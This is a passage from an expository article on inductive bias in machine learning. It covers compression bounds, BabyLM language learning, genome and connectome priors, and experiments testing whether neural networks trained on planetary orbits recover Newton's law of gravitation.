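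That bias can be very general. A preference for answers of low complexity is enough for learning whenever the data also have low complexity. A prior can express this preference by giving each function a probability of about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. A Boolean function of 20 inputs with a 1,000-bit program then has a probability of about $2^{-1000}$, compared with $2^{-1{,}048{,}576}$ if all such functions were equally probable. By this measure, a preference for simplicity is an extremely strong prior, although it contains no information about any particular subject.

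### A preference for short descriptions

Wilson argues that large networks have a soft bias of this kind, and illustrates it with a 150th-order polynomial whose penalty grows with the power of $x$. The polynomial followed both simple and complicated curves reasonably well, although it could also pass exactly through pure noise.

The example also shows that the Occam factor, which penalised the flexible theory of Mercury's orbit, penalises extra parameters only if the prior lets them vary widely. Bishop used the same kind of calculation to choose the order of a polynomial and found that it favoured an intermediate one. Wilson traces this result to Bishop's prior, which was equally wide for every coefficient. Under that prior, a high-order polynomial almost always swings wildly, so it is very unlikely to produce realistic data. If the prior is narrower for the coefficients of higher powers,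 the calculation can favour a polynomial of any order.

A theorem makes the idea exact. Suppose we fix a prior $P(h)$ over possible models before seeing the data, and training then selects a model $h$ whose error rate on $n$ independent examples is $\hat R(h)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its true error rate $R(h)$, on new cases from the same source, satisfies

$$R(h)\le \hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac1{P(h)}+\log\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

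The proof starts with a single model $h$ chosen in advance. The probability that its training error is more than $t$ below its true error is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. We set this limit equal to $\delta P(h)$, the model's share of the total failure probability $\delta$, and solve for $t$, which gives the square root above. The shares add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the bound holds for all the models at once, including whichever one training selects.

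We can choose a prior that gives a model of $C$ bits a probability of about $2^{-C}$. For a model that compresses to a million bits, $\log(1/P(h))$ is about 693,000. With $\delta=0.05$, the added term is 0.59 for a million examples and 0.06 for a hundred million. A term of 0.59 makes the guarantee useless for a yes-or-no question, since guessing has an error of only 0.5, but a term of 0.06 leaves it quite informative.

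The bound depends on how briefly we can describe the trained model, and the number of parameters does not appear in it. The description can be much shorter than the parameter count suggests. A network with a hundred million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 billion bits. If we used that figure, the added term for a hundred million examples would be 2.4, which is meaningless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the same network compresses to a million bits, the term is 0.06.

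Such guarantees can be fairly tight for real networks. Wilson cites work by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who used a tighter version of the bound above to prove, with 95 per cent confidence, that a CIFAR10 network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6 per cent. To get the same guarantee from the simple version with 50,000 images, a network would have to compress to about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, even if it made no training errors.

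The bound is also limited when the data are noisy. A model that reproduces every wrong label has to store which labels are wrong. If 5 per cent of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, this takes about 0.29 bits per label, so the added term cannot fall below about 0.3, however many examples there are. Compression therefore explains why flexible models succeed on fairly clean data, but not why interpolating nearest-neighbour methods succeed on noisy data.

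The bound also doesn't explain why training finds models that can be compressed. Wilson reports that larger networks, once trained, often take less memory to store than smaller ones, and calls the reason an open question. One suggestion is that, among the parameter settings that fit the data, those that describe simple functions vastly outnumber the rest. An experiment by Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues supports this. They drew parameter settings at random until one fit the training data, and on small problems the resulting networks predicted new cases about as well as networks trained in the normal way. Much of the bias towards simple functions must therefore come from the architecture and exist before training.

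### Fitting any dataset with one parameter

Von Neumann's joke assumes that a theory with few parameters is hard to fit to arbitrary data. This is true of the theories physicists usually write down, but not of every formula. Suppose we want to fit the values 0.412, 0.873 and 0.095 at $x=1$, 2 and 3. We can write their digits one after another to make the single parameter $\alpha=0.412873095$ and use the formula

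$$f(x)=\text{the fractional part of }1000^{\,x-1}\alpha .$$

Each step in $x$ moves the decimal point three places to the right, so the formula returns 0.412873095, 0.873095 and 0.095, correct to three decimal places. A longer $\alpha$ would fit a million points as easily. Steven Piantadosi published a smooth formula that does the same in 2018:

$$f(x)=\sin^2\!\big(2^{rx}\arcsin\sqrt\theta\,\big).$$

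Here $\theta$ is the only adjustable parameter, and $r$ is fixed beforehand according to the precision required.

These formulas don't predict new data points, and the first gives 0 for a fourth point whatever the first three were. The bound on true error explains why. Each new data point adds three digits, or about ten bits, to the parameter, so the description grows as fast as the data and the bound's added term stays at about 1.9 for any number of points. Some standard statistical models have infinitely many parameters and still do best on small datasets, because they strongly favour smooth curves. Physicists can safely judge a model by its number of parameters only because they also assume that each parameter needs few digits and enters a simple equation.

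### Do learning methods need theory?

Philosophers of science debate the related question of whether machine learning lets scientists draw conclusions from data without theory. Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that it does not, where "theory" includes any prior conception of the thing under study. On this argument, machine learning is a form of inductive inference, so Hume's problem of induction applies to it and it needs assumptions beyond the data. Andrews treats the no-free-lunch theorem as a formal counterpart of the argument.

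AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its designers drew on a great deal of biology. They supplied it with related sequences from many species, because two positions that tend to change together during evolution are probably in contact in the folded protein. They also penalised physically wrong bond angles during training.

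Andrews contrasts this with a popular way of studying which genes are active in individual cells. Researchers reduce data with very many dimensions to a two-dimensional picture, supposedly without human preconceptions. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter put a known shape through the procedure and could not recognise it in the result, which also contained groups that did not exist in the original. The method relied on assumptions about which distances matter, and its users had not examined them.

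Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, reply that building a model differs from using it. By "theory" they mean only knowledge of the particular science, such as biology, and not general statistics. Building a standard model of an epidemic requires such theory, because the modeller must first decide that people pass from susceptible to infected to recovered. The data then only set the rates. But an engineer who knows nothing about knees could take a network that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and retrain it to find arthritis in knee scans. They call such model-building "theory-indifferent". They agree that scientists need theory to interpret the results, and that theory often enters through the data, which experts have selected and labelled.

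They also accept that AlphaFold contains a lot of biology, but they argue that one model built with theory does not show that all models need it. They complain that Andrews moves between claiming that machine learning *should* use theory and claiming that it *must*. Andrews would presumably reply that choosing the problem and the data is part of the inference, even if someone else did it earlier.

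Much of this dispute is about how widely to use the word "theory". The no-free-lunch theorem shows that a learner needs assumptions, but not that they have to come from biology. Termine and colleagues attribute to Wolfgang Pietsch the stronger position that learning methods make no assumptions about how the quantities in the data depend on one another. The theorem does count against this position, because a method without any such assumptions could only guess.

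The network for brains and knees has a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears. This holds for most photographs and scans, so the engineer can ignore anatomy. If someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, no information would be lost, but the assumption would fail and the network would lose its advantage. A method can therefore use no theory from the field it is applied to and still have a substantial prior about the world.

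### Most language models have more data than parameters

Mitra describes modern machine learning as using more parameters than data values. This fits the networks trained on CIFAR10, which had about 30 parameters per training image. But Wilson points out that many large language models are not overparameterised. These models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, so each token of the training text is a value to fit. Alibaba trained its open Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. One of them has 32.8 billion parameters, so it was trained on about 1,100 tokens per parameter. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released the same year, has about a trillion parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 15 per parameter.

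Large language models don't interpolate their training data. They see most of their text only once or a few times, and nobody can predict the next word of a new text with certainty, so their training error stays well above zero. The theorem about methods that fit every noisy data point therefore doesn't explain their success.

When data are scarce, a strong prior becomes more useful, in language modelling as in physics. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues trained networks on as little as 200 million tokens. When they repeated the text more often and made the networks larger, the networks eventually overfitted. The best remedy for a single network was to penalise large parameters about 30 times more heavily than usual, which in Bayesian terms means a much narrower prior. By also averaging the predictions of several networks, they expected to match a standard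 method that used about five times as much data.

Others change the architecture. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) studies networks that apply the same layers repeatedly to compute more without more parameters. It tests them on the BabyLM Challenge, which limits the number of words a model may learn from but not the amount of computation.

### What models learn from a child's share of words

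The BabyLM organisers based their limits on estimates of how many words children hear, which *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) gives as 2 to 7 million a year. Children have heard about 50 million words by the age of five, when they handle syntax much as adults do, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). Qwen3's training text was roughly half a million times as long.

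Since 2023, entrants in the challenge have trained models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Bazin and colleagues collected these results:

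| Learner | Words of training text | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| MiniBERTa | 10 million | 73% |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million | 80% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | | about 90% |
| Adults' pooled judgements | | 96% |

GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million. GPT-2 only predicts the next word, whereas GPT-BERT also learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. This better design more than made up for having a tenth of the data. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) attributes the most consistent gains in the challenge's first round mainly to changes in architecture, training objective and preparation of the text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) again found that new architectures and objectives tended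 to work best, although the most popular approach was to present the text in a helpful order, for example from simple to complex.

The models do worst on the constructions that matter most to Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner that used only word order would move the first one. Children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on less than 100 million words barely beat chance at forming questions, and that adding more text within this limit did not help. On a wider set of such constructions, GPT-2 scored 65 per cent after training on 10 million words.

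The models have not learned what a child learns from a child's data, so these scores do not refute Chomsky, as some researchers had hoped they would. Bazin and colleagues stress that the scores do not support an innate grammar either, because another general-purpose learner might succeed. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that with so little text, a model's architecture, training method and starting values largely determine what it learns. A low score may therefore show only that the network's bias does not suit the task.

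The comparison with children is also rough, because most of the models read their text several times, up to the current limit of ten, whereas a child hears each conversation once. But children also see what people are talking about and get answers when they speak. The organisers have tried to give models some of this feedback and visual context. In the 2025 round, models that received feedback from a larger model generally scored lower than models trained on text alone, and models that also learned from pictures remained difficult to train. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2026 round added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese because the earlier training texts were all in English.

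GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score whether it was trained on 4.3 million words of transcribed conversations with children or 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models and children learn in different ways. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) makes a similar argument from the amount of data, attributing language models' learning to a very rich stimulus that people don't have. If so, we could infer little from the success of such models about how much innate structure people have.

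### What fits into a genome

Mitra attributes the efficiency of brains to inherited circuits. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at the same laboratory, showed in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that the size of the genome limits what those circuits can contain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds at most 6 billion bits. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion connections. Naming the neuron at the end of one connection takes about 36 bits, so listing every connection would take some $3.6\times10^{15}$ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

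The genome of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is large enough to specify every connection between its 302 neurons. Listing the roughly 7,000 connections would take about 63,000 bits, and the genome holds about 200 million. The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, so it can only supply rules for growing one, such as which kinds of neuron should connect to which. Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck and suggested that it may be an advantage, because rules short enough to fit in the genome are more likely to work in new situations. This reasoning resembles the compression bound, with evolution in place of training.

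In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tried the idea on artificial networks by training a small network to generate the connection strengths of a much larger one, as a genome generates a brain. They could compress several standard networks by a few orders of magnitude. Before any further learning, the regenerated networks performed nearly as well as fully trained ones. On harder problems, the compressed rules also helped the networks learn new tasks.

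The same arithmetic gives a rough comparison between the priors of brains and language models. Excluding general software libraries, the code that defines a language model's layers and training procedure takes up perhaps a million bits. The genome can hold 6,000 times as much, although much of it has nothing to do with the brain. A brain can therefore start life with far more specific information about its world than an untrained network can. The bottleneck argument sets only an upper limit on this information, so it cannot show how much a brain actually starts with.

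### Real wiring against shuffled wiring

If the brain's prior lies in its circuits, engineers could try to copy them. Mitra recommends copying how groups of similar neurons connect in vertebrate brains, which differs from the layout of most deep networks. Artificial vision systems often pass an image through dozens or hundreds of layers in one direction, whereas the primate visual system has five or six levels with strong feedback between them. In marmosets, some neurons in the hearing area connect directly to the area that first processes vision, while engineers usually analyse sound and images separately before combining them.

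Researchers have tested the idea mostly on fruit flies, because the adult fly's brain has a complete wiring map, or connectome. Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, turned this map into a network and attached a model of the fly's eye. Training could adjust the strength of existing connections, up to a limit set by the number of synapses, but could not add connections. Even before training, the network distinguished blue circles from yellow ones with 92 per cent accuracy. After training, it distinguished circles from stars with 64 per cent accuracy, and its accuracy at judging which colour had more dots rose from 64 to 85 per cent as the difference became more obvious.

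They then trained rewired versions for comparison. Networks with the targets of their connections chosen at random did better than the fly's own, reaching 70 per cent on circles and stars. Their connections were much longer, so a real brain wired this way would need far more material and energy. Correig-Fraga and colleagues conclude that the fly's wiring is the most accurate for the material and energy it needs. But one set of random networks was still more accurate after the researchers removed enough connections to match the fly's total length. The fly's wiring did better only than networks that also had the same mixture of short and long connections, and by a small margin.

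Such comparisons can also favour the real wiring unfairly. A connectome records which neurons connect, but not how easily each one fires or how fast its connections change. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, notes that modellers often adjust these unknown quantities until the real wiring works and then use the same values for the shuffled versions. Suppose that wiring makes no difference at all, and that the scores of the two versions vary across settings with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$. If the modeller keeps only the fraction $p$ of settings in which the real wiring scores best, and the scores follow a bell curve, it will appear to lead by

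$$\sigma(1-\rho)\,\frac{\phi(z)}{p},$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $z$ is the point with a fraction $p$ of the curve above it. With $\sigma=0.1$, $\rho=0.5$ and the best half of the settings, the real wiring seems better by 0.04, purely because of how the modeller chose.

Starting connection strengths can introduce a related bias in training. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), a network with the fly's wiring seemed to learn faster than a randomly wired one when the starting strengths were recovered from earlier training. The advantage disappeared when both networks started from the same random strengths.

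Liu repeated several comparisons under fairer conditions, and some advantages remained. Flies learn from reward and punishment through separate groups of dopamine-releasing neurons. Keeping the groups separate improved learning in 88 per cent of the settings in which the model worked well, and mixing them was never better. The ring-shaped circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing also needed its real layout.

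The advantage of real wiring also reversed for the output connections of the Kenyon cells, neurons in the fly's centre for learning about smells. Accuracy was 0.09 higher with the real wiring than with a shuffled version, even when Liu tuned each version separately, but 0.09 lower once the settings had to agree with measurements from living flies. At the mix of active cells that those measurements imply, the model with the real wiring could not learn at all. Flies do learn, so the model must be wrong, and the comparison cannot show whether the wiring helps.

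The surviving results suggest that inherited wiring matters more between kinds of neurons than between individual ones. Exchanging Kenyon cells of the same kind made no clear difference in 97 per cent of settings, and rewiring their inputs made none in 99 per cent. The second result agrees with earlier evidence that those inputs are largely random. A genome could specify a plan for connecting kinds of neurons, and Mitra also locates the brain's prior at this level. But these are models of one insect performing a few tasks, and none shows that copying a brain's plan reduces the data a large network needs. A plan that suits a fly also may not be best for a computer, because a long connection takes more of a fly's energy and material than a short one, whereas in a simulation it takes no more resources.

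## Can a network that predicts orbits find the law of gravitation?

Mitra doubts that machine learning can discover physical laws, and compares today's networks to the astronomy of Ptolemy, who predicted the positions of the planets in the second century AD by combining circles. Several groups have since tested this by training networks on planetary orbits and checking whether the networks contained anything like Newton's law of gravitation.

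### Fitting orbits with circles

In Ptolemy's system a planet travels round a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger circle, the deferent, with the earth near its middle. If we write positions in the plane as complex numbers, $e^{i\Omega t}$ is a point moving at steady speed $\Omega$ round a circle of radius 1, and the planet's position is roughly

$$z(t)=R_0e^{i\Omega_0t}+R_1e^{i\Omega_1t}.$$

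Each epicycle stacked on the last adds another term of the same form. Mathematicians call such a sum a Fourier series, and with enough terms it can follow almost any path that repeats. Gallavotti (2008) concludes in *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* that Greek astronomers were in effect looking for Fourier coefficients. Christián Carman and Ramiro Serra used 1,000 epicycles to trace the outline of the cartoon character Homer Simpson. Ptolemy used only a few circles for each planet, and historians have found no sign that medieval astronomers kept adding more.

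Ptolemy was wrong to assume that the planets move in circles around the earth, but such a flexible method can fit their directions anyway. Even Kepler's ellipses are close to sums of a few circles. For an ellipse of half-length $a$ and small eccentricity $e$, with the sun at $z=0$,

$$\frac{z(t)}{a}\approx-\frac{3e}{2}+e^{i\Omega t}+\frac e2\,e^{2i\Omega t}.$$

The first term shifts the circle off centre, the second is the deferent, and the third is an epicycle that turns twice as fast. *Copernicus's epicycles from Newton's gravitational force law via linear perturbation theory* (2008) identifies the terms the same way. For Mars, whose eccentricity is 0.093, these three terms give its direction from the sun to within about 8 arcminutes, the size of the error that made Kepler give up the circle. Two more epicycles would reduce the error to about 1 arcminute, so Kepler could have matched Tycho's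 observations without ellipses.

A model can fit the observed directions well and still be wrong about much else. Ptolemy's theory of the moon gives its direction well, but only by bringing the moon almost twice as close at some times as at others. If that were true, the moon would sometimes look almost twice as wide as at other times, which it never does. Gallavotti also points out that Greek astronomers could not study orbits different from the ones they observed. They took every radius and speed from observation, so they could not work out how Jupiter would move if its orbit were twice as large.

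### From Kepler's ellipses to Newton's force

Kepler's laws describe the shapes and timings of orbits. Each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and planets with larger orbits take longer by a fixed rule. Newton's law instead gives the acceleration of any body at a distance $r$ from a mass $M$:

$$\text{acceleration}=\frac{GM}{r^2}.$$

Newton's law also covers bodies that do not orbit the sun. The moon is about 60 times as far from the earth's centre as an apple on a tree, so its acceleration towards the earth should be $60^2$, or 3,600, times smaller than the apple's 9.8 m/s², which is 0.0027 m/s². A circular orbit with a radius of 384,000 km and a period of 27.3 days requires an acceleration of $4\pi^2r/T^2$, which is also 0.0027 m/s². A collection of ellipses does not relate the moon's motion to the apple's fall. Newton's law also corrects Kepler's laws, which are exact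 only when the sun alone attracts the planet.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, Newton's theory of gravity remained in dispute for most of the eighteenth century, especially because it gave no mechanism for gravity. Its advantage over Kepler's laws was that it applied to new cases, so a test of whether a network has found the law should involve a new task.

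### Ten million simulated solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave new tasks to a network that had learned only to predict orbits. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The orbit network was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and like them it learned by predicting the next token.

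Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets around a star of half to five times the sun's mass. They left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse. For each system they recorded the planets' positions at intervals of either a week or six months. Each coordinate had a range of a hundred times the earth's distance from the sun, which they divided into 7,000 bins, treating each bin as a token. The simulations gave 20 billion tokens for a network with 109 million parameters, or about 180 tokens per parameter.

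The network predicted new orbits very well. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions ($R^2 > 0.9999$). Even a hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stayed where it was.

Such accuracy does not show which quantities the network uses. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities at one moment determine all later motion, and physicists call these quantities the state of the system. Vafa and colleagues reasoned from the no-free-lunch theorem that a learner's inductive bias shows in how it generalises from a few examples, and they based a test, the inductive bias probe, on this idea.

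For the probe, they made 100 small data sets of 100 examples each, and labelled the examples in each set with a different weighted sum of the numbers in the state. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each set, which means that they trained it a little further on the new task. Each copy $m_D$ predicted labels for new orbits. For any two of these, $x$ and $x'$, the probe compares the predictions across all the data sets $D$:

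$$I(x,x')=-\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big(m_D(x)-m_D(x')\big)^2\Big].$$

If the network relies on the state, $I$ should be close to zero for two orbits in nearly the same state and well below zero for two in very different states. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues used an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. The network's values of $I$ had little relation to the oracle's. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and its predictions often differed for orbits in similar states.

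They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. In our own solar system, with 1 per cent of the true forces as examples, its predictions were poor. They then fine-tuned it on some 9,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions for others. They repeated the search on five samples of a thousand points each and got five different formulas, including

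$$F\propto\cos\big(\cos(2.19\,m_1)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad F\propto\sin\!\Big(r+8569.2+\frac1{m_1}\Big).$$

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The search found the correct law, $F\propto m_1m_2/r^2$, in all five samples when the predictions came from an oracle, a nearest-neighbour rule that used the two labelled cases with the most similar states. The oracle contained nothing about gravity except the choice of variables. A method with very weak priors was therefore good enough once it had the right variables. The transformer evidently had not extracted these variables from the orbits in a usable form.

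The experiment establishes that the network's predictions do not follow Newton's law. The five formulas do not show that the network switches between five laws. All the samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function, and a search for short formulas can easily give unstable results when the predictions are poor.

The comparison with the oracle was also somewhat uneven. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which the oracle received as an input. No network could infer that mass from the planet's path around a much heavier star, because all bodies fall alike and the path does not depend on it. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by adding two true force values from every test orbit to the training data. In the test on our solar system, they also rescaled the forces so that the masses did not matter, and the network still did badly. A second network,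 trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, did no better, and symbolic regression gave $F\propto m_1e^{-r}$.

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead learn mainly what helps them predict the next token. Networks trained on records of games nearly always proposed legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but allowed the same next moves as the true boards.

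The Othello results also raise doubts about how much a low probe score matters. A transformer trained on games scored lower than an untrained one, yet it later learned to tell which player had more pieces with 96 per cent accuracy, against 75 per cent for the untrained one. Vafa and colleagues report that probe scores correlate with such later performance, but they omit the signs of the correlations. Calculated from the scores and accuracies in their tables, the correlations are negative, largely because one untrained network had the best score and some of the lowest accuracies.

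They also ran a small test on three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and did not mention force. The masses do not change along an orbit, so anyone who tried an inverse-square law could have calculated every missing value from a single known one. Most of the models' answers were poor. Newton's law was surely in their training text, so the test shows that they failed to apply it here, but not whether they could have discovered it. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

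### Two positions or a hundred

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the transformer's failure to three features of its design. The first was the division of space into bins, each represented by a token. The network starts with an unrelated list of random numbers for each bin, even for neighbouring ones, and has to learn from the data which bins are close together. To check how well the trained network had learned this, they used a linear probe, which finds the weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that best matches a chosen quantity. For the planets' coordinates, the best match had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. In the network's internal representation, a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds.

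In a simpler test with waves instead of orbits, the error in this internal map followed the rule

$$1-R^2\approx0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}},$$

where $V$ is the number of bins and $D$ the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data. But large bins hide the force. Each bin in the original experiment was about 2.1 million km wide. The sun's pull changes the earth's displacement from one week to the next by about 2.2 million km, or roughly one bin, and it changes Neptune's by some 900 times less. At weekly intervals, nobody could read the force on a planet like Neptune from a few successive tokens.

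Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens caused the second problem. The network used each prediction as input for the next, so small errors grew, and the simulated planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct errors. With the best amount of noise, the network predicted better than the best version with tokens, whatever the size of the data set.

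It still did not compute forces, and the reason was the third feature, the long stretch of past positions that it could use. Newton's equation needs only the last two:

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}-\frac{GM\,\mathbf r_t}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2 .$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network that sees only two positions has to work out something like this last term. Liu and colleagues therefore varied the number of visible positions, and used linear probes to look for the force and for the numbers that fix the size, shape and direction of an ellipse:

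| Visible positions | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | larger |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | smaller |

The network given a long history of positions had learned something like Kepler's method, which fits an ellipse to the orbit, while the one given a short history had learned something like Newton's, which calculates the next position from the last two. The Kepler-like network predicted better because it could average out errors. If each position has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the straight-line part of Newton's equation, $2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}$, already has an error with variance $5\sigma^2$. An ellipse fitted to a hundred positions is much less sensitive to an error in any one of them.

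Anyone who chose the network with the smallest prediction error would therefore have chosen one that had learned ellipses instead of the force. Liu and colleagues knew to try two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equation. Their assumption that only the recent past matters is more general than the law of gravitation, and physicists make it in many other fields, but in this experiment it made the predictions less accurate.

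Ellipses were a sensible way to summarise a planet's past motion, because in Newton's theory the size, shape and direction of a lone planet's orbit never change. When every orbit in the data is a perfect ellipse, a description that also covers other motions would not improve a network's predictions. The ellipses would fail if a star passed by or a heavy planet orbited nearby. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would handle such unfamiliar cases better. Their test was also narrower than the original one. The star always had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and the network never needed anything like the concept of mass.

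Both kinds of probe also depend on what the researcher decides to look for. Vafa and colleagues looked for Newton's state, so a bad score could have meant that the network relied on ellipses rather than on a jumble of makeshift rules. Liu and colleagues looked for ellipses because Kepler had found them. For a phenomenon whose law nobody knows, researchers would not know which quantities to probe for. A linear probe shows only that a quantity can be read from a network, not that the network uses it. To show that the network uses an encoded force, researchers would have to change that force and see whether the predicted orbit changed accordingly.

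### Building in the laws of motion

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, assumed much more at the start, and recovered the law of gravitation. They used a graph network, which treats each body as a node and each pair of bodies as a link. As *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) explains, the parts of such a network correspond naturally to forces and to their addition. Lemos and colleagues made the correspondence exact:

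$$\mathbf a_i=\frac1{m_i}\sum_j\mathbf F_{ij},\qquad \mathbf F_{ji}=-\mathbf F_{ij}.$$

The first equation is Newton's second law, that acceleration is force divided by mass. The second equation is his third law, that two bodies act on each other with equal and opposite forces. The network had to learn only the masses $m_i$ and how the force $\mathbf F_{ij}$ depends on the displacement between two bodies. Its inputs were displacements instead of absolute positions, and it learned to treat all directions alike by training on randomly rotated data.

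The data covered 30 years of motion, in half-hour steps, for 31 bodies: the sun, the planets and the larger moons. They came from a NASA service that calculates positions from equations of motion fitted to observations, so they were far more complete than anything Kepler or Newton had.

Lemos and colleagues then applied symbolic regression to the learned force. They used PySR, Cranmer's program, with which Vafa and colleagues later analysed their transformer. It builds formulas from a list of allowed operations, then repeatedly alters them and keeps the promising ones. A preference for simplicity enters through the list of operations, a limit on length and a score for each formula, which compares it with the next simpler candidate:

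$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{decrease in error}}{\text{increase in complexity}}.$$

The program measures complexity by counting terms and operations, so an extra term has to improve the fit substantially, much as an extra parameter has to improve it enough to outweigh its Occam factor. Which laws count as simple depends on the operations the program is allowed to use. Lemos and colleagues allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Vafa and colleagues also allowed sines, cosines and exponentials, which is why their nonsensical laws contain so many of them.

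Out of more than a hundred million candidates, the formula with the highest score was Newton's:

$$\mathbf F=-\frac{G\,m_1m_2}{r^3}\,\mathbf r .$$

The formula also predicted orbits much more accurately than the network it came from over the three years set aside for testing. The network's orbits drifted away from the true ones after several months. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the learned force with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from about 9 per cent to 1.6 per cent. The worst estimates were for bodies with little effect on others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons.

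Here the law predicted better, whereas in the experiment with networks given two and a hundred positions, the network that encoded the force predicted worse. These results are compatible because a network that encodes the force with an $R^2$ of 0.999 still makes small errors at every step, and its estimate of a planet's speed is based on two positions. An exact formula removes the errors caused by encoding the force imperfectly, and good measurements of position and speed remove most of the error caused by estimating the speed.

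Lemos and colleagues fixed the laws of motion in advance and left the law of gravitation to be inferred from the data, the same division that Friedman makes. They say they would have failed without these assumptions. Newton also relied on the laws of motion when he inferred the law of gravitation from the orbits, so an objection that this left little to discover would apply to him too.

Some earlier programs relied on more prior knowledge of physics than was claimed. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson reported that a program had found the laws of pendulums and other moving systems without any such knowledge. In 2012 Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer showed that the program's method of scoring formulas already contained Newton's second law. Programs can sometimes find suitable variables on their own, though. The network in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*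 (2024) described motion under gravity with combinations of the distance and the rate at which the distance changes.

### Forces in a dusty plasma

Rediscovering gravitation is a safe test because the answer is already known. In *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (2023), Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues applied a constrained learner to forces that physicists knew only approximately. They studied a dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas with small solid particles floating in it, like the material in Saturn's rings. They suspended 9 to 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, in argon plasma and tracked them in three dimensions. One recording of 15 particles lasted only 49 seconds.

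Three small networks learned the force between two particles, the force from the surroundings and the drag from the gas. Yu and colleagues built in Newton's second law and assumed that particles act on each other in pairs, along the horizontal line between them. They left out the third law because ions stream down past each particle and leave a wake below it, so a higher particle can act on a lower one through its wake, but not the other way round. In the learned forces, when two nearly identical particles were close together at different heights, the force on one was about twice the force on the other. The graph network for the solar system could not have represented this, because the third law was built into it as a hard bias.

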